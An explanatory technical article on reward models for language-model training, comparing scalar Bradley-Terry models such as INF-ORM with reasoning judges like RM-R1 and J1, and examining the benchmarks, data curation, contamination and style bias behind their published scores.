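# Scalar reward models trained on curated preference data, compared with reasoning judges

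## Two kinds of reward model and the benchmarks that compare them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. Developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. A program can check a sum, but not a letter of condolence in the same way. A reward model instead learns from examples of answers that people or other models preferred.

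Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists two further uses for reward scores, which are filtering training data and selecting answers when the language model is in use. Developers usually select answers by best-of-N, in which the language model produces N answers to one prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

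In 2025, public benchmarks compared two kinds of reward model. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer without explanation, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis before giving a verdict. The judges beat older scalar models on several tests, but they were also trained on different data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of scalar models trained on far better data, then outscored the published judges in its makers' own comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the judges' advantage over older scalar models came from reasoning and how much from data.

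### Preference pairs and the scalar model

Both kinds of model learn from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). In the classic procedure, a paid annotator reads both answers and picks the better one. Labels can also come from another language model or from an automatic check, such as running code against its tests.

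Developers build a scalar reward model from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels. Nearly all scalar models use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) set out in *RewardBench*, the rule turns two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is the better one:

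P(chosen is better) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

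If the model scores the chosen answer 1.0 and the rejected answer 0.0, the difference is 1, the probability is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.50 and the loss 0.69, and if they were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same loss as 1.0 and 0.0. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

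The formula also treats every label as correct. Suppose a model already scores the better answer 3 points above the worse one. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.05 and training barely changes the scores. If the annotator labelled the pair the wrong way round, the loss is 3.05. The strength of the push on the scores equals one minus the probability the model gives the labelled winner, so it is 0.95 for the wrong label and 0.05 for the right one, about twenty times as strong. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage where the model was most clearly right. Data curation, which means selecting, relabelling, correcting or discarding pairs before training, targets this problem.

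### The reasoning judge

A generative reward model gives its evaluation as text. The simplest version, called LLM-as-a-judge, is an ordinary chatbot prompted to compare two answers. A reasoning judge adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a long analysis and receives a reward when its final verdict matches the label.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) shows the basic design. The model takes a prompt and exactly two answers, writes out its reasoning, and then names the winner in a fixed format that a program can read. It may not declare a tie. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the judges they trained at Meta learned to write out criteria for each case, draft a reference answer, compare the candidates with it, and recheck whether each candidate is correct.

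Most reasoning judges are pairwise, which means they read two answers together and pick one. Scalar models are pointwise, which means they score each answer alone. But Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise reasoning judge, which reasons about one answer and then gives it a score from 0 to 10. A pairwise judge can compare the two answers directly, but it tends to have position bias, so swapping their order can change its verdict. A pointwise model cannot have this bias because it sees only one answer at a time.

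A reasoning judge needs more computation than a scalar model. The scalar model processes the prompt and the answer in a single pass. The judge also has to read both, and then needs another step of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so an analysis of a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps, one after another.

Best-of-N sampling widens the compute gap between scalar models and reasoning judges. A scalar model scores 32 candidate answers in 32 passes and then sorts them. A pairwise judge has no scores to sort, so *Reward Reasoning Model* runs a knockout tournament in which candidates are paired at random and the winners advance. This takes 31 comparisons, each with its own written analysis. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts per comparison raises the number of analyses to 155. Comparing every pair of candidates just once would take 496. In their survey,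 Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight models or cascades of checks where many answers need scoring quickly.

### Seven benchmarks

A reward model benchmark is essentially a set of preference pairs with labels that its makers trust. A model's score is how often it prefers the answer labeled as better. Seven such benchmarks recur in comparisons from 2025, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses all seven.

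Lambert and colleagues published the original **RewardBench** in March 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. The prompts fall into four sections: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The labels come mostly from how the pairs were built, and people then verified them. Coding pairs rank correct code above code with a bug, and pairs in the easier chat section rank a strong model's answer above a weak model's. Safety pairs may rank a refusal above a dangerous reply, or a helpful reply above a needless refusal. Most of the benchmark tests correctness that can be checked, though the chat pairs also involve some taste.

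**RewardBench 2.** The successor by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Each of its six domains has its own source of labels:

- For factuality, two language models judge each answer independently, and a label stands only if they agree.
- For precise instruction following ("answer without the letter u"), a program checks the constraint.
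- For mathematics, a majority vote over sampled answers proposes the label and a person checks every item.
- For safety, a language model applies written rubrics, and people again check every item.
- For focus, the makers alter the prompt slightly to produce off-topic answers, which are wrong by construction.
- For ties, the makers wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

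Outside the ties domain, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A model that ranked the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank it above all three only 73% of the time. In the ties domain, a model earns credit for ranking every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right answers.

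**PPE Preference.** *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced two benchmarks, together called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The preference half is the purest test of taste among the seven benchmarks. Its 16,038 pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. More than 6,000 people voted, in over 121 languages. Accuracy excludes ties, and guessing gives 50%. A perfect score is nearly impossible because voters disagree with one another. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling of some earlier human preference test sets at 60 to 70%.

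**PPE Correctness.** The other half of PPE uses checkable answers instead of opinions. Frick and colleagues took five existing tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. They had four language models answer each prompt 32 times and used the tests' original checkers to mark the answers. They removed most prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right. From each remaining prompt they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

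The 32 answers also allow a best-of-N test, which plots the quality of the selected answer as N rises from 1 to 32. The curve should rise, since a larger set is more likely to contain a right answer. But it can also bend downwards, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

**RMB** (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 everyday situations, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with prompts from real users. GPT-4 produced the labels by listing the qualities a good answer to each prompt should have, then rating each answer on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore measures how well a reward model matches GPT-4's preferences. When human annotators compared a sample of the pairs themselves, they agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

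One part of RMB uses ordinary pairs of answers, where random guessing scores 50%. In the best-of-N part, a model passes only if it ranks the best answer above all of the worse answers, of which there are at least two. A model that assigned random scores would pass at most a third of the time, and a judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would pass at most a quarter of the time. The overall result averages the two parts, so guessing would score about 42% at most.

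*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to expose style bias, which means preferring an answer for its length, formatting or tone rather than its content. In one example, an existing scalar model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, received 4.48. A second answer, which changed only "superposition" to the wrong concept, "entanglement", received 4.47. A third repeated the error at greater length and received 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a barely over 50% chance that the correct answer beats the short wrong one, and about a 46% chance that it beats the long wrong one.

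RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can identify the correct answer regardless of style. Unit tests and reference answers determine which answers are correct in code and mathematics, and human annotators check the factual errors inserted into the wrong chat answers. Each right and wrong answer appears in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Pairing them gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Random guessing scores 50%, and a model that favors style over correctness can score lower. A leading scalar model of 2024 scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons.

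*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses 350 pairs of answers to test correctness on hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, getting the question right on one attempt and wrong on another, so style gives little indication of which answer is correct.

Tan and colleagues run each pairwise judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. They give 50% as the random baseline and describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt as no better than guessing. But a judge that guessed at random each time would get only about 25% of the pairs right under their two-order rule, so GPT-4o did better than the comparison suggests. For a scalar model, 50% is the correct baseline because its scores do not depend on order.

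| Benchmark | Source of the label | What it tests | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Construction of the pair, human verification | Mostly correctness | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models and people, by domain | Correctness | 25% (ties scored separately) |
| PPE Preference | Votes of Chatbot Arena users | Taste | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | Automatic checkers of existing tests | Correctness | 50% |
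| RMB | GPT-4 ratings | Taste | 50% on pairs, a third or less on best-of-N |
| RM-Bench | Unit tests, reference answers, annotators | Correctness under style bias | 50% |
| JudgeBench | Known answers to hard questions | Correctness | 50% for scalar models, about 25% for pairwise judges |

### Separating reasoning from data

These tests can be used to compare the effects of reasoning and data in a two-by-two design. One axis is whether the training data is older or curated, and the other is whether the model reasons in writing before it decides. Each letter below stands for a benchmark score.

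| | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Older preference data | A | B |
| Curated preference data | C | D |

Let A and B be the benchmark scores of a scalar model and a reasoning judge trained on older data, and let C and D be their scores when trained on curated data. The gain from reasoning is B − A on older data and D − C on curated data. The gain from curation is C − A for the scalar model and D − B for the reasoning judge. The two gains from reasoning may differ. If careful labels already teach a scalar model what a judge would have to work out in writing, D − C will be smaller than B − A.

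The main comparison of 2025 was between reasoning judges trained on older data and scalar models trained on curated data. Because the two groups differed in both data and method, the result cannot show how much curation or reasoning contributed. If the scalar models won by five points, for example, curation could have added five points and reasoning none, or curation could have added fifteen and reasoning ten.

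Comparisons between finished models are even harder to interpret, because models from different teams differ in more than these two respects. On the two PPE benchmarks combined, Whitehouse and colleagues report 69.6% for their largest judge and 67.5% for a scalar model from DeepSeek. The judge has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, while the scalar model has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 237,000 pairs of different origin. The judge's backbone scored 65.8% when simply prompted to judge, so the special training added less than four points. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the order is reversed, with 60.9% for a scalar model trained on a million pairs and 59.8% for the judge.

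Scoring rules also differ. Whitehouse and colleagues showed their judge each pair of responses in one random order on PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but required the right verdict in both orders on JudgeBench. The stricter rule is reasonable, since a judge whose verdict changes with the order is unreliable, but it can only lower a pairwise judge's score and doesn't affect a scalar model's. RewardBench 2 slightly favors generative models, because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each one and reported the better result.

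A matched comparison avoids these difficulties by changing only the data or only the use of reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares its reasoning judges with DirectJudge, which was trained on the same data and backbones, with the same inputs, but gives its verdict immediately. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the overall score from 90.4% to 91.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 80.2% to 82.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

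The small changes in total score combine large gains and losses in individual sections. In the reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, the larger model gained 7.4 points and the smaller one 10.5. The larger model lost 4.0 points on harder chat, and the smaller one lost 4.8 on safety. DirectJudge still gives its verdict as text, so the experiment isolates the effect of written reasoning but does not test whether a scalar output would do better or worse. The experiment also covers only the upper row of the design, where it measures B − A. Measuring D − C would require a judge and a non-reasoning model that share the same curated data.

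## INF-ORM and the limits of the first RewardBench

Several 2025 papers on reasoning judges measured their gains against one scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. INF (2024), an AI company, released it with a short model card, and in December 2024 it ranked first on the original RewardBench with a score of 95.1%. INF took roughly 80,000 existing preference pairs, had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer was, and trained a 70-billion-parameter backbone on the result, without large-scale data curation.

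### The Skywork pairs

The pairs come from Skywork, the group that later built Skywork-Reward-V2. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets, four of them from a family called Magpie, and kept 81,973.

| Source | Pairs kept | Content | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Synthetic prompts and answers, mostly mathematics and code | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
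| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Rejected answers that look polished but contain errors | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | General requests, mostly from real users | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Safety prompts designed to trick a model | People |

People labelled only 17% of these pairs. Nearly three quarters have labels from ArmoRM, so training on the set is largely distillation (training one model on the outputs or labels of another). Each Magpie prompt came with five answers from a Llama model. The answer ArmoRM scored highest became the chosen one, and the answer it scored lowest became the rejected one.

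Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of their two ArmoRM scores. They kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in code and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, which the team attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. They corrected for this by subtracting small fixed amounts from the weaker models' scores, but did not search for the best amounts.

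Adding all the adversarial safety pairs hurt general accuracy more than it helped safety, so the team kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This filter would remove many wrong labels, but also correctly labelled pairs that were hard.

The selection raised RewardBench scores. On an 8-billion-parameter backbone, a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs gave 86.9%, the unfiltered 378,000 pairs gave 91.8%, and the final set gave 92.5%. On a 27-billion-parameter backbone, the figures were 88.1%, 92.6% and 93.8%. Better sources added more than four points, and filtering added about one. These gains for scalar models came from data alone, but the team measured them only on RewardBench.

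RewardBench's maintainers then warned the team that about 5,000 prompts in one of the Magpie datasets might overlap with the benchmark. Magpie obtained its prompts by giving a language model only the opening marker of a user's turn and letting it generate the request. The maintainers suspected that this model, Llama 3.1 405B, had been trained on the benchmark's prompts.

Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' decontamination script, which looks for runs of words that appear in both the training data and RewardBench, and removed the matching pairs from that dataset. The number of matching training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445. The roughly 77,000 remaining pairs form version 0.2, which INF used. The remaining matches involved 460 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, down from 673.

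After the removal, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing the remaining matches as well made almost no difference. Leaked prompts normally raise a score, so the overlap probably did little to inflate these results.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more serious flaw in the same Magpie dataset, which makes up about 30% of the Skywork pairs. A stray formatting marker consistently appears in the rejected answers but not in the chosen ones. A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly by detecting the marker, without checking any of the mathematics or code. Once it does so, its loss on these pairs is close to zero and it learns almost nothing more from them.

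INF's model card lists no step that removes these pairs. Chen and colleagues dropped them before training their reasoning judges, so part of the judges' lead over INF-ORM may come from cleaner data.

### Three changes to the standard recipe

An ordinary preference pair records which answer is better but not by how much. Liu and colleagues had tried seven other loss functions on the Skywork pairs, and none beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss on average. But those functions used only the same yes-or-no labels.

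*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected more informative labels. Annotators marked each chosen answer as slightly better, better or much better, coded as 1, 2 and 3. The team compared two ways of using this grade. One subtracts it from the score difference inside the Bradley-Terry formula, which penalises the model unless the gap between the two scores is wide. The other multiplies the whole loss by the grade, so a grade-3 pair counts three times. On RewardBench, the multiplied loss reached 92.7%, while the subtracted version and the plain loss both reached 91.5%.

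INF adopted the multiplied version:

loss = −α · d · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here d is the grade, and α is the same constant for every pair. INF's first change was to have GPT-4o supply the grades. INF then replaced the values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10. It reports that this worked better but gives no figures. GPT-4o did not change which answer counted as chosen, and the scale has no grade for a pair labelled the wrong way round. If GPT-4o gave such pairs the lowest grade, the scheme would reduce their influence but could not correct their labels.

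We can work out what the weights do from an example on the model card. Tom has 20 oranges, gives away five, buys three, and shares what he has equally with four friends. The correct answer divides 18 oranges by five people and gets 3.6 each, while the wrong one leaves Tom out, divides by four and gets 4.5. INF-ORM scores the correct answer 4.97 and the wrong one 2.89, a gap of 2.08. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer wins with probability σ(2.08), or 0.89.

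Suppose this were a training pair, with α set to 1:

| | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, −d · log 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| Push on the scores, d · (1 − 0.89) | 0.11 | 1.11 |

With d = 1, the push can never exceed 1, however badly the model misranks the two answers. A grade-10 pair that the model already ranks correctly with 89% confidence therefore moves the scores more than any grade-1 pair can. Its push falls to 0.11 only when its score gap reaches about 4.5. Training with these weights therefore concentrates on clear-cut cases and keeps widening those gaps.

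INF's second change was to add a hidden layer before the linear layer that produces the score. A standard scalar model has only the linear layer, so its score is a weighted sum of the backbone's final internal values. The hidden layer lets the score also depend on interactions between those values.

Third, INF trained two models and averaged them with equal weight. The two scored 94.3% and 94.4% on RewardBench, and the average scored 95.1%. Before averaging, INF's models scored about the same as Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which reached 94.3% after training on the same pairs with the plain loss and a backbone less than half the size.

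INF published no test of the grades on their own, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came close in *HelpSteer3-Preference* by training the same 70-billion-parameter backbone once on INF's graded pairs and once on the Skywork pairs. The graded version scored 76.3% on RM-Bench, against 73.6% for the Skywork version, and 66.9% against 64.9% on JudgeBench. Light relabelling seems to have helped, though the JudgeBench difference is only seven of 350 pairs.

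### Style bias on RM-Bench

Besides its Hard comparisons, RM-Bench has Normal ones, in which the two styles match, and Easy ones, in which the right answer has the more attractive style. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues report 92.1% for INF-ORM on Easy, 80.0% on Normal and 54.0% on Hard. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, the top model on RewardBench did little better than a coin toss. (The paper's text gives the gap between Normal and Hard as 36 points, but the figures in its table are 26 points apart.)

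A model could score high on RewardBench and still have this bias. InternLM2-20B-Reward, an older scalar model, scored 90.2% on RewardBench, five points below INF-ORM, but 62.8% on the Hard comparisons. Training on the Skywork pairs does not always lead to a score near 50% either. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a model on INF's graded pairs that scored 64.5% on Hard, though it used a newer version of the Llama backbone and a different training set-up.

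Three different averages for INF-ORM are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues report 75.4% on RM-Bench and, in the same table, 73.8% over all seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report 70.9% on RM-Bench, and *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeats that figure for its strongest scalar baseline.

Different weighting probably explains most of the gap between 75.4% and 70.9%. Chen and colleagues give RM-Bench's four subject areas equal weight, although safety has 441 prompts and chat only 129. INF-ORM scored 94.8% on safety and 66.3% on chat. Counting every prompt equally raises its average in their results from 70.9% to 73.9%, leaving 1.5 points unexplained. The same adjustment brings their figures for three other scalar models (ArmoRM, InternLM2-20B-Reward and OffsetBias-RM) to within a point of those in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which suggests that Liu and colleagues weight by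 prompt.

How large the judges' advantage looks depends on which INF-ORM score is used. Chen and colleagues' best judge scores 83.9% on RM-Bench, 13 points above INF-ORM in their table. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists the same 83.9% next to its own 75.4% for INF-ORM, a lead of 8.5 points.

### RewardBench's artefacts and saturation

In some RewardBench pairs, the formatting shows which answer is preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that the chosen answers to RewardBench's mathematics prompts put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading that reads "Answer". A model can therefore score well on these prompts by preferring boxes, without checking the mathematics. INF-ORM scored 99.1% on RewardBench's reasoning section, but Chen and colleagues found that it scored 65.6% in mathematics and 56.8% in code on RM-Bench. RM-Bench is harder by design, so formatting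 is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A second artefact affects the harder chat section, where GPT-4 rather than people supplied some of the labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues split this section by the source of the label and compared their own best model with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter one:

| Subset of the harder chat section | Label from | HelpSteer2-Preference model | Skywork model |
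|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar natural | People | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| LLMBar neighbor | People | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| LLMBar manual | People | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3% | 91.5% |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7% | 86.5% |

Skywork's model leads by at most 2.2 points on the subsets labelled by people, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned GPT-4's preferences from the OffsetBias pairs. They were explaining a rival's lead over their own model, but the pattern is consistent with their explanation. If Skywork's model were simply better at hard chat comparisons, it should have led by a similar amount on the human-labelled subsets. INF-ORM learned from the same OffsetBias pairs, with added grades from GPT-4o, which may also have raised its 91.0% score on harder chat.

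The top RewardBench scores were also close to the maximum in December 2024, with only 2.2 points separating the first model from the tenth. INF-ORM's lead of 0.8 points over second place corresponds to roughly 25 pairs. After further filtering Skywork's data, Liu and colleagues had already reached a higher score, 96.8%, with a model they chose not to release, partly because they wanted to test it further in RLHF. They wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

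In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were either derived from Skywork's 2024 reward models or trained on very similar data. They also compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Models with higher RewardBench scores generally did better on the newer benchmarks, but gains from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably carry over. The team, which was arguing for its own new dataset, took these results as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

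INF-ORM only partly fits that interpretation. It beat Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model by 0.8 points on RewardBench, but by 3.7 on JudgeBench and 7.8 on RM-Bench. RewardBench scores were already so close to the maximum that they could hardly reflect the improvement. INF-ORM's larger backbone may account for much of that improvement.

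## The reasoning judges and the data they were trained on

INF-ORM scored far lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, and the reasoning judges made their largest gains over it on RM-Bench. In April 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues presented DeepSeek-GRM, the first of the main judges, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. RM-R1, J1 and the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) followed in May, and Jiao and colleagues at NVIDIA added BR-RM in October. The five teams trained their judges in nearly the same way but started from different backbones and used different preference pairs.

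### The shared training loop

All five teams use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). One round works as follows:

1. The judge reads a prompt with its candidate answers, usually two, and writes several separate analyses, each ending in a verdict. RM-R1 writes seven per pair and BR-RM eight.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label. In most of the papers a match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch −1.
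3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each analysis its "advantage".
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the analyses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A penalty keeps the judge from drifting far from its starting point.

Suppose six of eight verdicts match the label. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each matching analysis has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has −1.73. If all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

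This loop handles wrong labels differently from the Bradley-Terry loss, which produces its largest gradients when a scalar model is confidently right and the label is wrong. If all eight of a judge's verdicts contradict a wrong label, the pair provides no training signal. But if one of the eight agrees with the wrong label, that verdict's advantage is 2.65, and training strongly reinforces a faulty analysis. Judges may therefore tolerate some label noise that a scalar model's developers would have to remove by curating the data, but only on pairs where the judge's verdicts are unanimous.

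The reward depends only on the verdict, so an analysis that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason receives the same reward as a sound one.

Because of step 3, rewards of 1 and 0 should also have the same effect as rewards of 1 and −1. Whitehouse and colleagues tried both on their 8-billion-parameter judge. With the negative reward, its RM-Bench score fell from 73.4% to 70.8% and its JudgeBench score rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. If they used the standard normalisation, these differences are probably mostly due to chance, and a gap of two or three points between judges is weak evidence that one is better.

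### How the five judges differ

DeepSeek-GRM first writes "principles", which are criteria for the given prompt, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise because every answer gets its own score, but the model reads the answers together. Its scores vary between runs, so the team adds up the scores from many runs. With 32 runs, its average over four benchmarks rose from 69.9% to 71.0%. The average reached 72.8% when a separate scalar model discarded the half of the runs with the least reliable critiques, so the strongest version of DeepSeek-GRM is a hybrid.

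RM-R1 sorts each prompt into one of two types. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and grades the answers against it. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the judge to imitate written analyses of about 8,700 answer pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the analyses, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote the roughly one quarter that were wrong after seeing the correct verdicts.

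On RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone raised the 32-billion-parameter backbone's score from 85.8% to 89.5%. Asking for rubrics and sorting the prompts raised it to 90.8%, and adding the distilled analyses raised it to 91.4%. The team also trained a second set of judges without the distillation from Claude and o3, using backbones that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

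Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 without a distillation stage or human labels. They took 17,000 real user prompts, had a language model write a distorted version of each, and used the answer to the distorted version as the rejected answer. For another 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer is one that reached the wrong result. The labels are therefore cleaner than most, at least in mathematics, so J1 has an advantage in data as well as method. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs without J1's kind of reinforcement learning. J1 outscored it on PPE by 1.7 points at 70 billion parameters and by 5.7 at 8 billion.

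J1 also addresses position bias. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict in 36.8% of cases when the answers swapped places. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders cut this to 28.7%. The pointwise version gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of cases.

*Reward Reasoning Model* adds little to the basic loop. Its judges start from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which can already reason at length. They draw on a pool of about 420,000 preference pairs, compared with the 237,000 used in DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning.

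BR-RM splits the analysis into two turns. In the first, the judge picks one to three criteria, such as logical reasoning or safety, from a fixed list and notes suspected errors in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those notes and gives its verdict. Jiao and colleagues also tried three and four turns, and accuracy fell on all three of their benchmarks. They suspect the judge starts to invent errors when it has to keep looking for them.

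| Judge | Backbone | Size of training set | Origin of the training data | Distillation before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2, 27B | 1.27 million fine-tuning examples, then 237,000 for reinforcement learning | General instructions and preference data | Sampled critiques, filtered for correct verdicts |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 or R1-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | About 72,000 pairs | Skywork (54,146), code (8,000), mathematics (10,000) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, or DeepSeek-R1 through the backbone |
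| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 pairs | Synthetic | None |
| RRM | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | About 420,000 pairs | Skywork, Tülu 3, synthetic pairs labelled by GPT-4o or by automatic checks | DeepSeek-R1, through the backbone |
| BR-RM | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | At most 51,200 pairs drawn from a larger pool | Skywork, HelpSteer3, code, mathematics | None reported |

### Data shared with INF-ORM

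At least three of the five judges were trained on the Skywork pairs that INF-ORM also used. These pairs make up three quarters of RM-R1's data, after Chen and colleagues removed the subset with the stray formatting marker. RRM's pool is more varied, but training sampled it unevenly. Five of every eight pairs used to train the 32-billion-parameter model came from Skywork, as did five of every seven for the 7-billion-parameter model. Only BR-RM used HelpSteer3, a newer set with human labels.

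About 44% of RM-R1's training pairs are Magpie pairs, which the scalar model ArmoRM labeled. INF-ORM learned from many of the same labels, so better preference pairs are less likely to explain RM-R1's whole lead over it. In Chen and colleagues' RM-Bench results, the best RM-R1 judge scores 83.9%, INF-ORM scores 70.9%, and ArmoRM scores 67.7%.

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports a best-of-N test in which models picked one of 32 candidate answers to each problem from the MATH test set. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge picked a correct answer 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model, which was trained on the Skywork pairs alone. Practice on verified mathematics pairs cannot explain the gap, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's training mix contained none of the pairs labelled by automatic checks.

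The judge's backbone had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions before it saw any preference pairs, and the scalar model's Gemma backbone had not. A scalar model built on the judge's backbone might therefore have closed part of the gap. The three remaining explanations for the gap are written reasoning, a backbone that is better at mathematics, and any contribution from the extra or cleaner pairs.

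### The argument for reasoning

The judges' makers also have a theoretical reason to expect reasoning to help. Their argument rests on three premises:

- A scalar model tends to learn surface correlates of the label, such as length or formatting, because these often predict which answer is better.
- Some errors come to light only when someone checks the answer, for example by redoing a calculation.
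- Checking takes intermediate steps, and a scalar model has nowhere to write them down.

If all three hold, a judge that writes before it decides should catch errors that a scalar model misses.

The stray marker in the Skywork pairs and INF-ORM's results on RM-Bench both support the claim about surface correlates. Chen and colleagues also offer a formal argument, which concerns a robust feature of an answer, such as accuracy, and a trivial one, such as length. Suppose developers keep only high-quality examples for a model to imitate, and the two features disagree more often in the examples they discard. Disagreement is then rarer in the training set than in the world. If the features disagree in 10% of the kept half and 30% of the discarded half, the true rate is 20%, but the rate in the training set is only 10%. The model therefore gets fewer chances to learn that length and accuracy can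 disagree. Reinforcement learning provides more of these chances because it also trains on the bad cases.

The proof is sound, but it compares reinforcement learning with imitation and does not cover scalar models, which are trained on the rejected answers too. Surface correlates also come from the training pairs, so a developer could remove them by curating the data and keep the scalar model.

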